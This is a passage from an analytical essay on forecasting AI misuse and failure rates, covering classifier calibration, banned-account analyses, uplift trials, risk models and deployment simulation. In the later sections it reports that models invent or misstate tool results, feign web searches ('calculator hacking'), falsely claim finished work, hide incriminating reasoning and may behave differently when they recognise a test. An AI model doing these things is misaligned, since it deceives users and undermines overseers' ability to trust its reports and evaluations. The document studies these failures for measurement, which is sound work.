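| French translations | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| Chinese translations | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |

Calibration worsened most. On WildJailbreak the score still ranked prompts fairly well, but its calibration error was eight times as high as before. To see how much the base rate contributed, Luo and colleagues reweighted each collection so that harmful and harmless prompts counted equally. The old threshold then reached an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, close to the best possible 0.796, so the base rate seems to explain most of the threshold problem for this score and collection. For two other scores, the gap was larger after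 the same reweighting.

A change in base rate can't cause the drop in AUC, so the text within at least one class must have become harder to classify. The odds correction alone therefore couldn't have restored the probabilities. Recalibrating on the original data wasn't reliable either. It improved calibration on five of the changed sets, but raised the calibration error from 0.041 to 0.171 on prompts translated into another language and back into English. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google's detectors for cyber misuse, likewise concludes that robustness to such shifts remains difficult to achieve.

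Luo and colleagues changed the prompts themselves, whereas real users change their behaviour in response to safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that sophisticated actors exploit the similarity between harmful and legitimate research to hide their intent. Hiding intent changes P(X | Y) for harmful users and can make misuse look rarer than it is. Suppose adaptation reduces the sensitivity in the worked example from 0.95 to 0.50. A developer who still assumes 0.95 would estimate a base rate of about 0.5 in 10,000 and conclude that misuse had halved, even though the same number of people were attempting it.

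Changes among harmless users can cause larger errors. If a new product attracts many security students and the false positive rate rises from 1% to 2%, the formula gives a base rate of about 1.1%, over a hundred times the true rate.

The classifier also changes, so an estimate of the base rate of misuse needs error rates for the exact version that produced the flags. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to the company. Later that month, Anthropic retrained the cyber classifier after a report of a way around it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the new version blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. In August, Anthropic redrew the boundary for biology, which cut the number of requests handed to a weaker model by about 85% in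 its tests. Neither change is evidence of how many users meant harm.

Unlabelled traffic allows one partial check. Under label shift, the score distribution in the new traffic must be a mixture of the harmful and harmless distributions from the test. If misuse is very rare, it should look almost exactly like the harmless distribution. A clear difference means the harmless traffic has changed or misuse is more common than expected. A flag rate well below the tested false positive rate rules out label shift. But passing the check doesn't prove the correction is valid, because harmful users whose messages now score like harmless ones wouldn't show up in the distribution.

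### What banned accounts can show

Data on real misuse would help show whether harmful users are changing. The most detailed public analysis is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat posed by the user, the model's capacity to help, and the actual or potential impact.

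The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. If each half contained a similar number of accounts, chance can't plausibly explain a difference of that size. Guru and colleagues also found a modest shift from preparing tools towards operating inside networks that the users had already entered, though the most common techniques stayed much the same. This is some evidence that the harmful class is changing. If it is, a classifier's sensitivity measured in early 2025 might not hold a year later.

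Two traits analysts often use to judge attackers were weak predictors of risk. Technical sophistication correlated with the rest of the risk score at 0.28, and the number of different techniques correlated with the score at 0.27, so each accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The kind of help users sought was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through a compromised network averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

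These correlations describe differences among banned accounts and don't measure how well either trait separates malicious users from ordinary ones. The data contain no negatives, meaning accounts that investigators examined and found harmless. Of the banned accounts, 80% misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If 80% of comparable ordinary users also use it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and using the tool is no evidence of malice. If only 20% do, the ratio is 4. The analysis has no figure for ordinary users, so we can't use it to calculate the likelihood ratio, a false positive rate or a base rate.

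The banned accounts also can't be used to measure a classifier's true sensitivity, because they leave out everyone Anthropic failed to catch. A developer could run a new classifier on these accounts and measure the share it flags, but that share would probably overstate its sensitivity to misuse in general, since the accounts that earlier systems caught are likely to be easier to detect. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques used, which may favour heavier users.

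The rise in risk is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to it. Anthropic's classifiers help to find accounts to ban, and their scores are also part of the risk score, so a change in the classifiers could raise the share of high-risk accounts by affecting both which accounts are banned and how they are scored. Removing Claude's grade of each user's technical sophistication from the risk score hardly changed the ranking of accounts, but the classifier scores remained in it. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to look for the signs of high risk that this analysis identified, so future sets of banned accounts will probably contain more users with those signs, even if the population of malicious users stays the same.

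## Predicting harm from capability scores

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so they should get the same score on a hacking test run without safeguards. Their expected harm could still differ a lot because they have different users and safeguards.

As the earlier calculation with high- and low-capability models showed, a prediction of harm from the score alone can lose both its calibration and its discrimination in a new population. An analyst can do better by adding the other causes of harm. For misuse, a simple way to organise them is

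expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

A more capable model can raise all four numbers, but each also depends on things that no test of the model measures. The number of attackers depends on who has access and how many of them intend harm. The chance of success depends on the attackers' skill, the safeguards they must get past and the target's defences. The damage depends on what the target has to lose and how quickly it can recover.

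In a made-up example, a company considers offering the same model either to vetted customers or to everyone:

| | Vetted customers | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 5 | 50 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 4% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected yearly damage | $1 million | $4 million |

Attempts by the public are less likely to succeed, but the expected damage is four times as high because there are ten times as many attackers. An analyst with only the score would have to make the same forecast for both releases.

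### Averaging over the new setting's mix

If a test has measured risk separately in several groups, an analyst can reweight the results to fit a new setting. Let r_g be the chance that an attempt from group g succeeds, and let w′_g be the share of attempts in the new setting that come from that group. The average chance of success there is

R′ = Σ w′_g r_g

where the sum runs over all the groups.

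The formula relies on each r_g measured in the old setting still being right in the new one. This means the change must be a covariate shift, with the group as the input.

Whether that is plausible depends on how the analyst defines the groups. If the analyst groups people only by skill, and the new setting has weaker safeguards, novices will succeed more often there than in the test, and reweighting the groups cannot correct for this. Defining the groups by skill, safeguards and defences together would help, but it requires much more data. Three levels of skill, two of safeguards and three of defences make 18 groups, so a trial with 157 participants would average about nine people per group.

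### Two trials with human participants

RAND ran a trial with 157 participants for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 to measure how much AI tools help people hack, and published the results in May 2026. It randomly assigned half of the participants to work with AI tools and half without them. The participants attempted cybersecurity challenges, including three attack chains that each covered an attack from start to finish.

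At every skill level, the uplift in completing these chains was mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, so those chains couldn't have shown whether AI helps people who are skilled enough to come close to finishing.

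The two figures for the easiest chain can illustrate the reweighting formula. If 10% of the people attempting it are novices, the average uplift is

0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.3 percentage points

If 90% are novices, it is

0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 5 = 16.7 percentage points

The average uplift estimated from the same trial is therefore more than two and a half times as large in the second population, even though the effect on each kind of user is the same in both.

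This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the figures are so uncertain. If the trial had about 40 people in each of four groups (novices and technical participants, with and without AI) and about half of them finished, each uplift would have a margin of error of about 22 points. The 13-point gap between the uplifts for novices and technical participants would have a margin of about 31. Chance could explain the whole difference between 6.3 and 16.7.

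The formula also takes the number of attackers as given, but AI may change that number. RAND found that novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which it interprets as "onboarding", in which AI gives people the basic skills or the motivation to carry on. Outside a trial, the same effect could lead people to attempt attacks they would not otherwise have tried.

For example, suppose that 90 technical attackers succeed 40% of the time without AI and 45% with it, while 10 novices succeed 10% of the time without it and 28% with it. AI raises the expected number of successes among these 100 people from 37 to 43.3, an average uplift of 6.3 percentage points. If AI also leads another 100 novices to try, they add 28 expected successes, bringing the total to 71.3. That is nearly double the number without AI, and most of the increase comes from people whom a trial with a fixed list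 of participants would leave out.

RAND's results also depend on the safeguards in place. Half of the participants with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. People using a model without safeguards might have gained more.

AI may also increase the number of attempts by saving time. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. The comparison includes only people who finished. If AI helped some slower people finish, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the true time saving could be larger.

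A biology trial also supports this conclusion. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

That is somewhat reassuring about novices using those models, but a trial of this size can easily miss a meaningful effect. With two groups of about 76 people, a rise in completion from 10% to 20% would reach statistical significance only about four times in ten. Because all the participants were novices, the results also can't be reweighted to estimate the risk for a population that includes trained biologists.

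Both trials also used models that are now old. RAND's participants used several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025. OpenAI's models have since progressed through GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on the Zero Energy network, to GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded on it.

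A new model can change the risk in every group at once, so reweighting the old results won't bring them up to date. The trials found small and uncertain effects, which shouldn't reassure anyone about a model released a year later.

### Risk models built on benchmarks

Running a new trial for every model would be slow and expensive, whereas developers can run benchmarks on a new model quickly. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have therefore tried to connect benchmark scores to harm through explicit risk models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The method has six steps:

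1. Choose the scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The categories suggested for cyber risk allow 560 combinations. The team consulted four cybersecurity experts and settled on nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It favoured attacks that were common and realistic, and in which AI seemed likely to help.
2. Break each scenario into factors. These are the four numbers in the formula for expected damage. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, given success at the step before.
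3. Estimate a baseline. The team used incident data and case studies to estimate each factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI, and an expert reviewed each model.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability. The team used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 "capture the flag" exercises, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden answer to find. BountyBench consists of 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them.
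5. Map scores to factors. Experts look at a benchmark task and assume it is the hardest one that an AI model can reliably solve. They then estimate each factor for attackers who have that model. They answer alone first, discuss their reasons with the other experts, and answer again.
6. Combine the estimates. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result is a distribution of expected yearly damage.

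The method makes the other causes of harm explicit, which a capability score doesn't. If a new setting has fewer attackers or richer targets, an analyst can change that factor and keep the others fixed. The method's forecasts can also be tested. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses don't change, that is strong evidence against the model.

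The fifth step is the weakest. As Murray and colleagues acknowledge, no objective data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of the factors, so the connection depends entirely on the experts' judgement. Some of the pairings are also strained. Neither benchmark tests the ability to manipulate people, although several scenarios depend on it. For ransom negotiations, the team used Cybench because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well attackers could encrypt a victim's files.

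A deeper problem is that the relation between score and capability can change when developers change how they train models, though Murray and colleagues do not put it this way. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved about 20% of Cybench and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 60%. If a developer achieved the same rise by training on puzzles like those in Cybench, the risk model would predict the same increase in harm, even if the new model were hardly more useful to a criminal.

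The opposite error occurs when a benchmark becomes too easy. Two models that solve every task get the same score and therefore the same predicted risk, however much they differ on harder problems. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks that the models of the time couldn't complete, but would need harder ones as models improved.

The nine models also leave out two causes that often differ between settings. Murray and colleagues assume that defences stay the same as AI improves, arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that attackers have full use of the AI model's dangerous capabilities, because determined users can still get round safeguards.

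They suggest accounting for better safeguards by multiplying by the chance that an attacker gains unrestricted access to the AI. That factor should apply only to the damage that AI adds, since attackers without access can still do the damage they would have done before. For example, suppose AI would raise yearly damage from $100 million to $200 million if every attacker had access. If half of them get access, the expected damage is $150 million. Multiplying the whole $200 million by one half would wrongly give $100 million, the same as the damage without AI.

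### The numbers behind one scenario

The most fully documented of the nine models concerns ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by criminal groups of about ten people. Its baseline, without AI, is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

This calculation simply multiplies the central estimates. The full method uses the whole range for each factor, and the ranges are wide. The number of groups runs from 1 to 40, and the number of attempts per group from 75 to 500. Those two factors alone give a range of 75 to 20,000 attempts a year, although both are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

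The baseline involves a lot of judgement, as the figure of 200 attempts a year shows. Murray and colleagues chose it after making three estimates: 150 from how many attacks a group could manage, 350 from how many successful attacks criminals have carried out, and 400 from how much income a group would need to stay motivated.

The second and third estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed. The finished model puts the chance at 6.4%, which would raise the two estimates to about 550 and 625. The past record provides evidence about the number of successful attacks, which is attempts multiplied by the chance of success, but it doesn't determine either factor on its own. Estimating each factor separately can therefore give a total that doesn't fit the record.

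Changes that an expert might regard as minor can also have a large combined effect, because the model multiplies them. Nine of the steps in this scenario can fail. If each had a 74% chance of success, the attack would succeed about 7% of the time, close to the model's figure. Raising each step's chance to 79% would increase that to 12%. If AI also raised the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per success by 20% each, the total damage would be about three times as high.

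For this scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI. Each considered ten factors at five levels of capability, making 50 estimates per round. Because this takes so much work, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other eight scenarios, instructing it to answer as five different security specialists.

The team tested this substitute on the ransomware scenario. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the humans could predict an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as Claude's.

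In the models, AI of late 2025 raises the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowers it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to Claude's view that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the ranges Claude gave. These tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which removed the small chance of very large values and so lowered the average. A forecast can therefore fall even if AI makes no attacker less dangerous.

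Murray and colleagues advise against using the models' exact numbers for decisions, and that seems right. The models are more useful for finding which factor matters most and where experts disagree.

### What experts take a score to mean

An earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), shows one such disagreement. It asked experts whether a criminal group would succeed in creating and deploying malware, one step in an attack on a large company. Forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts looked at five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours.

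The experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could complete Cybench. Only seven experts finished the exercise, and the team discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question.

The second range is wide largely because the experts' two discussion groups disagreed. For a task that took the fastest human team about four hours, three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while two in the other both gave 33%. Members of the first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such a task would help them a great deal. The second group thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, and that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of being able to do it.

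The two groups disagree about how strongly the score and the harm are connected, and a more precise score wouldn't settle that. If nothing else changed, the first group's estimates would imply that AI more than doubles the damage, and the second group's that it adds about a third. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't help, and recommend uplift studies because these measure something closer to the real task. The procedure may also have contributed to the split. The experts had about 15 minutes for each task, and people who discuss their views in separate groups may end up further apart. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates with each task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

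In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reran both expert studies with panels made up only of language models. In the pilot, a GPT-5.1 panel differed from the more worried human group by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. In the ransomware study, the language models' probability estimates were again close to the human ones, but their estimates of the numbers of attackers and attempts diverged.

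Agreement between the panels and experts doesn't show that either is right, since nobody knows the true values. Lorenz and Fritz therefore also had the panels estimate an AI agent's benchmark score, which was known, from the other agents' results. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at between 0.91 and 0.98. These strong correlations are evidence that the panels can predict scores, but not that they can predict harm. The panels were also overconfident. The ranges they called plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

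Rerunning the ransomware study exposed a problem with one of its questions. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but most of the language models started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human ones. In a model that multiplies its factors, a misunderstanding like this could count the 30% twice and make the predicted ransom payments less than a third of what they should be.

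### Asking for the total directly

If so much depends on judgement, it might be better to tell experts everything known about a model and ask them how much damage its release will cause. They could then use far more information than two benchmark scores and account for how the factors affect one another.

Such effects may be large. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success in the ransomware scenario. With the other factors fixed, the yearly damage doubles from about $100 million to $200 million. But more profitable attacks may attract more criminals, and if the number of groups also doubles, the damage reaches $400 million. Heavy losses may then lead companies to improve their defences, which would reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues accept that a higher chance of success could attract more attackers, but their models don't include this effect.

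They also accept that breaking a problem into steps can make the answer less accurate. The steps will miss some of the ways an attack could happen, while an expert who judges the overall outcome may allow for them without listing them. If experts agree about each step but disagree about the overall outcome, multiplying their estimates for the steps hides the disagreement.

They reply that a narrow question is easier to answer well, because estimating the total requires an expert to weigh many factors at once. A detailed model also shows which step holds attackers back, and so where better defences would do the most good. If two experts disagree, their estimates for each step show where they differ.

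The last two points are good reasons to build the models, but they don't show that the totals are accurate. The first point does concern accuracy and is plausible for questions about a single technical step. It seems less convincing for the number of attackers, where the human estimates varied most and the feedback between profit and crime matters. Researchers could also use both approaches, by asking the same experts to estimate the steps and the total before an AI model's release and comparing the answers with the losses that follow. If the product of the steps is far from the experts' direct estimate, the risk model has probably left out something they consider important.

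### Whether easier tests give early warning

Evaluators often can't test a dangerous capability directly, because the test would be unsafe or because no model can yet pass it. They may instead use precursor evaluations, which test simpler abilities that a model would presumably need first. Evaluators hope that models will pass these tests before becoming dangerous.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals that their developers or users don't share), checked this assumption against its own work. It found that its precursor evaluations had limited power to predict the results of the scheming evaluations it ran later (*Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power for our in-context scheming evals*, 2025).

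Apollo's result concerns one organisation's tests of one kind of behaviour, so precursor tests for hacking or biology might do better. Some evidence suggests they can when the tasks are similar. In the pilot study, Murray and colleagues note that AI models rarely solve a Cybench task that took humans a long time without also solving the quicker ones. But Apollo's result suggests that a test may not give early warning just because its tasks look like components of a dangerous task.

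Predicting a later score from a precursor score is common-cause prediction again, so it works only to the extent that both tests draw on the same abilities. A model might also have every ability the precursor tests measure but lack another that the dangerous task requires, or it might complete the task in a way the evaluators didn't expect.

Taking reassurance from a failed precursor test requires the stronger assumption that no model can do the dangerous task without the simpler ability. Evaluators can check this by looking for models that failed the precursor test but passed the harder one. A single clear case refutes the assumption, provided the model failed because it lacked the simpler ability and not because of poor prompting or a refusal. Finding no such case is weaker evidence, especially if only a few models have passed the harder test.

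Early warning also requires predictions about models better than any seen before, which are the hardest to get right. Lorenz and Fritz found that their panels' largest error on CyberGym, a third cybersecurity benchmark, came when the agent they were predicting had outperformed every agent in the briefing. A precursor test that worked for past models could fail in the same way for the first model with a new dangerous capability.

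## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real conversations

The risk models in the previous section depend on experts to judge what a test score means for the outside world. A developer can skip that step when forecasting how often a new chatbot will give a certain kind of bad reply. The developer can take conversations people had with the old chatbot, have the new one write the next reply, and count the bad replies.

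Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
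3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of failure, measure the share of replies that fail, and freeze that share as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The new model writes only the last reply, and the old model wrote any earlier ones. Williams and colleagues also simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

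### The conversation as a cause

Williams and colleagues describe replacing the model as an intervention on a running system. Treating the whole method as causal prediction is an inference, but a fairly direct one. The conversation so far is the cause and the graded reply is the effect, since rewriting the conversation could change the reply, while changing the grade would leave the conversation as it was. The mechanism between them consists of the new model, its instructions and tools, and the grader. If h is a conversation, then

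forecast = Σ D_old(h) × P_test(failure | h)

actual rate = Σ D_new(h) × P_live(failure | h)

where D_old and D_new are the mixes of conversations before and after release, and both sums run over all conversations. The forecast can go wrong because users bring different conversations, which is covariate shift. It can also go wrong because the new model responds differently to the same conversation in the test environment and in the live product, which is mechanism change.

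The developer runs the new model on the replayed conversations, so the forecast doesn't depend on the new model behaving like the old one. This is an advantage over predicting from a capability score, which requires assuming that the score means the same for the new model as for earlier ones.

Covariate shift still matters, because the forecast is an average over conversations. If the new model fails most often on coding questions and attracts more programmers, the overall rate will be higher than forecast.

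### What the graders count

The study covers 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern misaligned behaviour, such as inventing web search results. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, graded every reply.

The category for violent wrongdoing counts ChatGPT replies that comply with requests for help with violence, whether or not harm follows. A reply to a curious teenager counts the same as a reply to someone planning an attack, and the study doesn't track what either person did next. Forecasting harm from these rates would still require the other factors in the previous section, such as the user's skill and the target's defences.

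Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair but hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all deceptive replies, the forecast and the later measurement will both be half the true rate, so they will still agree. For some kinds of deception, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning to determine what the model intended. Such deception may become harder to detect, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

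The authors all work for OpenAI, which made the models, designed the grading and holds the conversations. Outsiders can't repeat the main study because the conversations are private. But the authors registered their hypotheses in advance and report results that count against their method.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Leaving out Codex matters for cyber misuse, since most of the accounts in Anthropic's analysis of banned users had misused a coding tool.

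The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April 2026. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the GPT-5.4 forecasts in the main analysis were blind to the outcomes, although the team finished them after the release.

Simulation was good at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Among forbidden-content failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). Predictions from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a curated set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, were correct in 7 of 13 (54%).

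The two methods gave different answers in five of those cases, and simulation was right every time. But three of the five concerned extremism, where the curated prompts produced no failures in any of the models and so couldn't indicate a direction. Without extremism, simulation has a much smaller lead, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10 for the prompts.

Over all 60 combinations of a failure and a release, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. This shows that simulation can distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not that the forecasts are calibrated, since forecasts that were all ten times too high would correlate just as well. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also gives the median error, a better guide to calibration, as a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that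 size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

The individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely in quality. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
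| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was very accurate, predicting a threefold increase that a developer relying on the old rate would have missed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Simulation predicted that this behavior would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, at 21 times the forecast rate.

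Simulation did not beat the simplest alternative, which is to assume that each failure rate will stay the same as the previous model's. The preregistered comparison scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures. Simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better).

That average depends heavily on the most common failures. Leaving out the category for fabricated facts would have put simulation ahead, and leaving out the one for tool results would have put it much further behind. The average over these 20 unequal categories is therefore not enough to show which method is better.

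Williams and colleagues point out that simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which are the categories a developer cares about most. But nobody knows before the release which categories will change that much, and if they are chosen afterwards, a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on them.

Simulation forecast failure rates better than estimates from the curated prompts did (p = 0.047). The team corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmatory. That correction and another in the comparison with the previous model's rates both made their method look less impressive.

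### Where the errors came from

To separate the effect of new conversations from that of an unrealistic environment, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations. One came from the deployment of GPT-5.2, as in the forecast, and the other from GPT-5.4's own deployment. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / actual = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / actual)

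Both rates on the right-hand side come from the simulation. Only the conversations differ between the two rates in the first ratio, so it measures covariate shift. The second ratio compares the simulation with the live product on the same mix of conversations, so it measures the mismatch between environments. The two effects can partly cancel. For example, if old conversations raise a forecast to 1.5 times the actual rate and the environment mismatch halves it, the forecast is 0.75 times the actual rate.

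The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product. They have since fixed it, but some mismatch remained in later versions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 compares a simulation of GPT-5.5 with real GPT-5.5 traffic and reports a median error of 1.5 from the environment alone, with several errors too large to be noise.

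Comparing simulations of the old and new models can reduce the problem. If the simulated environment halves both models' failure rates, the ratio between them is still right. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5.6 Sol and predicted, for example, that the model would misrepresent its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. The approach fails if the environment affects the two models differently, as it might if only one of them often uses a tool that the simulation handles badly.

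In this study, mechanism change did more damage than covariate shift, at least among the worst errors. This fits the causal account, in which a prediction from causes can stay accurate when the mix of causes changes but has no protection when the mechanism changes. The result is also encouraging for developers, because they have more control over their test environment than over what users will ask.

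The result might not hold for a larger change in use. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out a few months apart in the same product, and people used them in largely similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence of robustness to a step change in model capabilities. People had little reason to ask an older model to break into a hardened network, so old conversations may contain few such requests, but a model that can do it may attract many.

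The way people use a model also changes between releases. For the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest sampling from the most recent conversations instead of from a long period.

### Public conversations from 2023 and 2024

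Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested replay on conversations much less like current use. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of chats that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and had five newer OpenAI models write the final reply. They then graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure and compared the failure rates with those in real traffic.

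They found that 95% of the predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 11, of the real rate. A prediction of 10 failures per 100,000 would be within that margin if the real rate were anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. WildChat can therefore help an outside researcher tell a common failure from a rare one, but it can't support a precise estimate of how often a failure occurs.

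For ordinary chat, old conversations from WildChat were a surprisingly good substitute for recent private data. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with the private data. Forecasts from WildChat were also right about which of two models would have the lower failure rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

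Predictions were much less accurate for failures connected with agents, meaning models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. In six such categories, including false claims of finished work, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme misses may have inflated that figure, because only about 5% of all predictions missed by more than a factor of 11. Still, it makes sense that WildChat worked poorly here, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and few resembled the long tasks that people now give to agents.

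Covariate shift therefore seems to do limited damage if the old conversations include the kinds of request that matter, even in different proportions, because an analyst can give the rare kinds more weight. It does much more damage when those kinds are missing from the old data, because there is nothing to reweight.

Outside researchers also lack access to the models' full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

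### Failures too rare to appear

According to OpenAI, the method can't measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a simulation of 200,000 replies contains no failures of some kind, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 100,000, the upper 95% confidence limit. A product that sends 100 million replies a day could then produce up to 1,500 such failures daily.

Finding rare failures takes very large samples. A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies has less than a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample more of the conversations that seem risky and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. This would help only if the old traffic contained conversations that could trigger the failure.

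The search for unknown failures has had one success so far. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their automated search would have revealed it before release. But they checked this in retrospect, and calculator hacking was fairly common in that model. The catastrophic misuse that dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to anticipate would be far rarer. OpenAI accordingly describes simulation as a supplement to adversarial testing, not a replacement.

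### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently, perhaps better, when it recognises a test. The causal graph then has an arrow from the setting to the reply, and a failure rate measured in the test may not apply in real use even if the conversations are identical. Replaying real conversations should reduce this problem because they lack the usual signs of a test.

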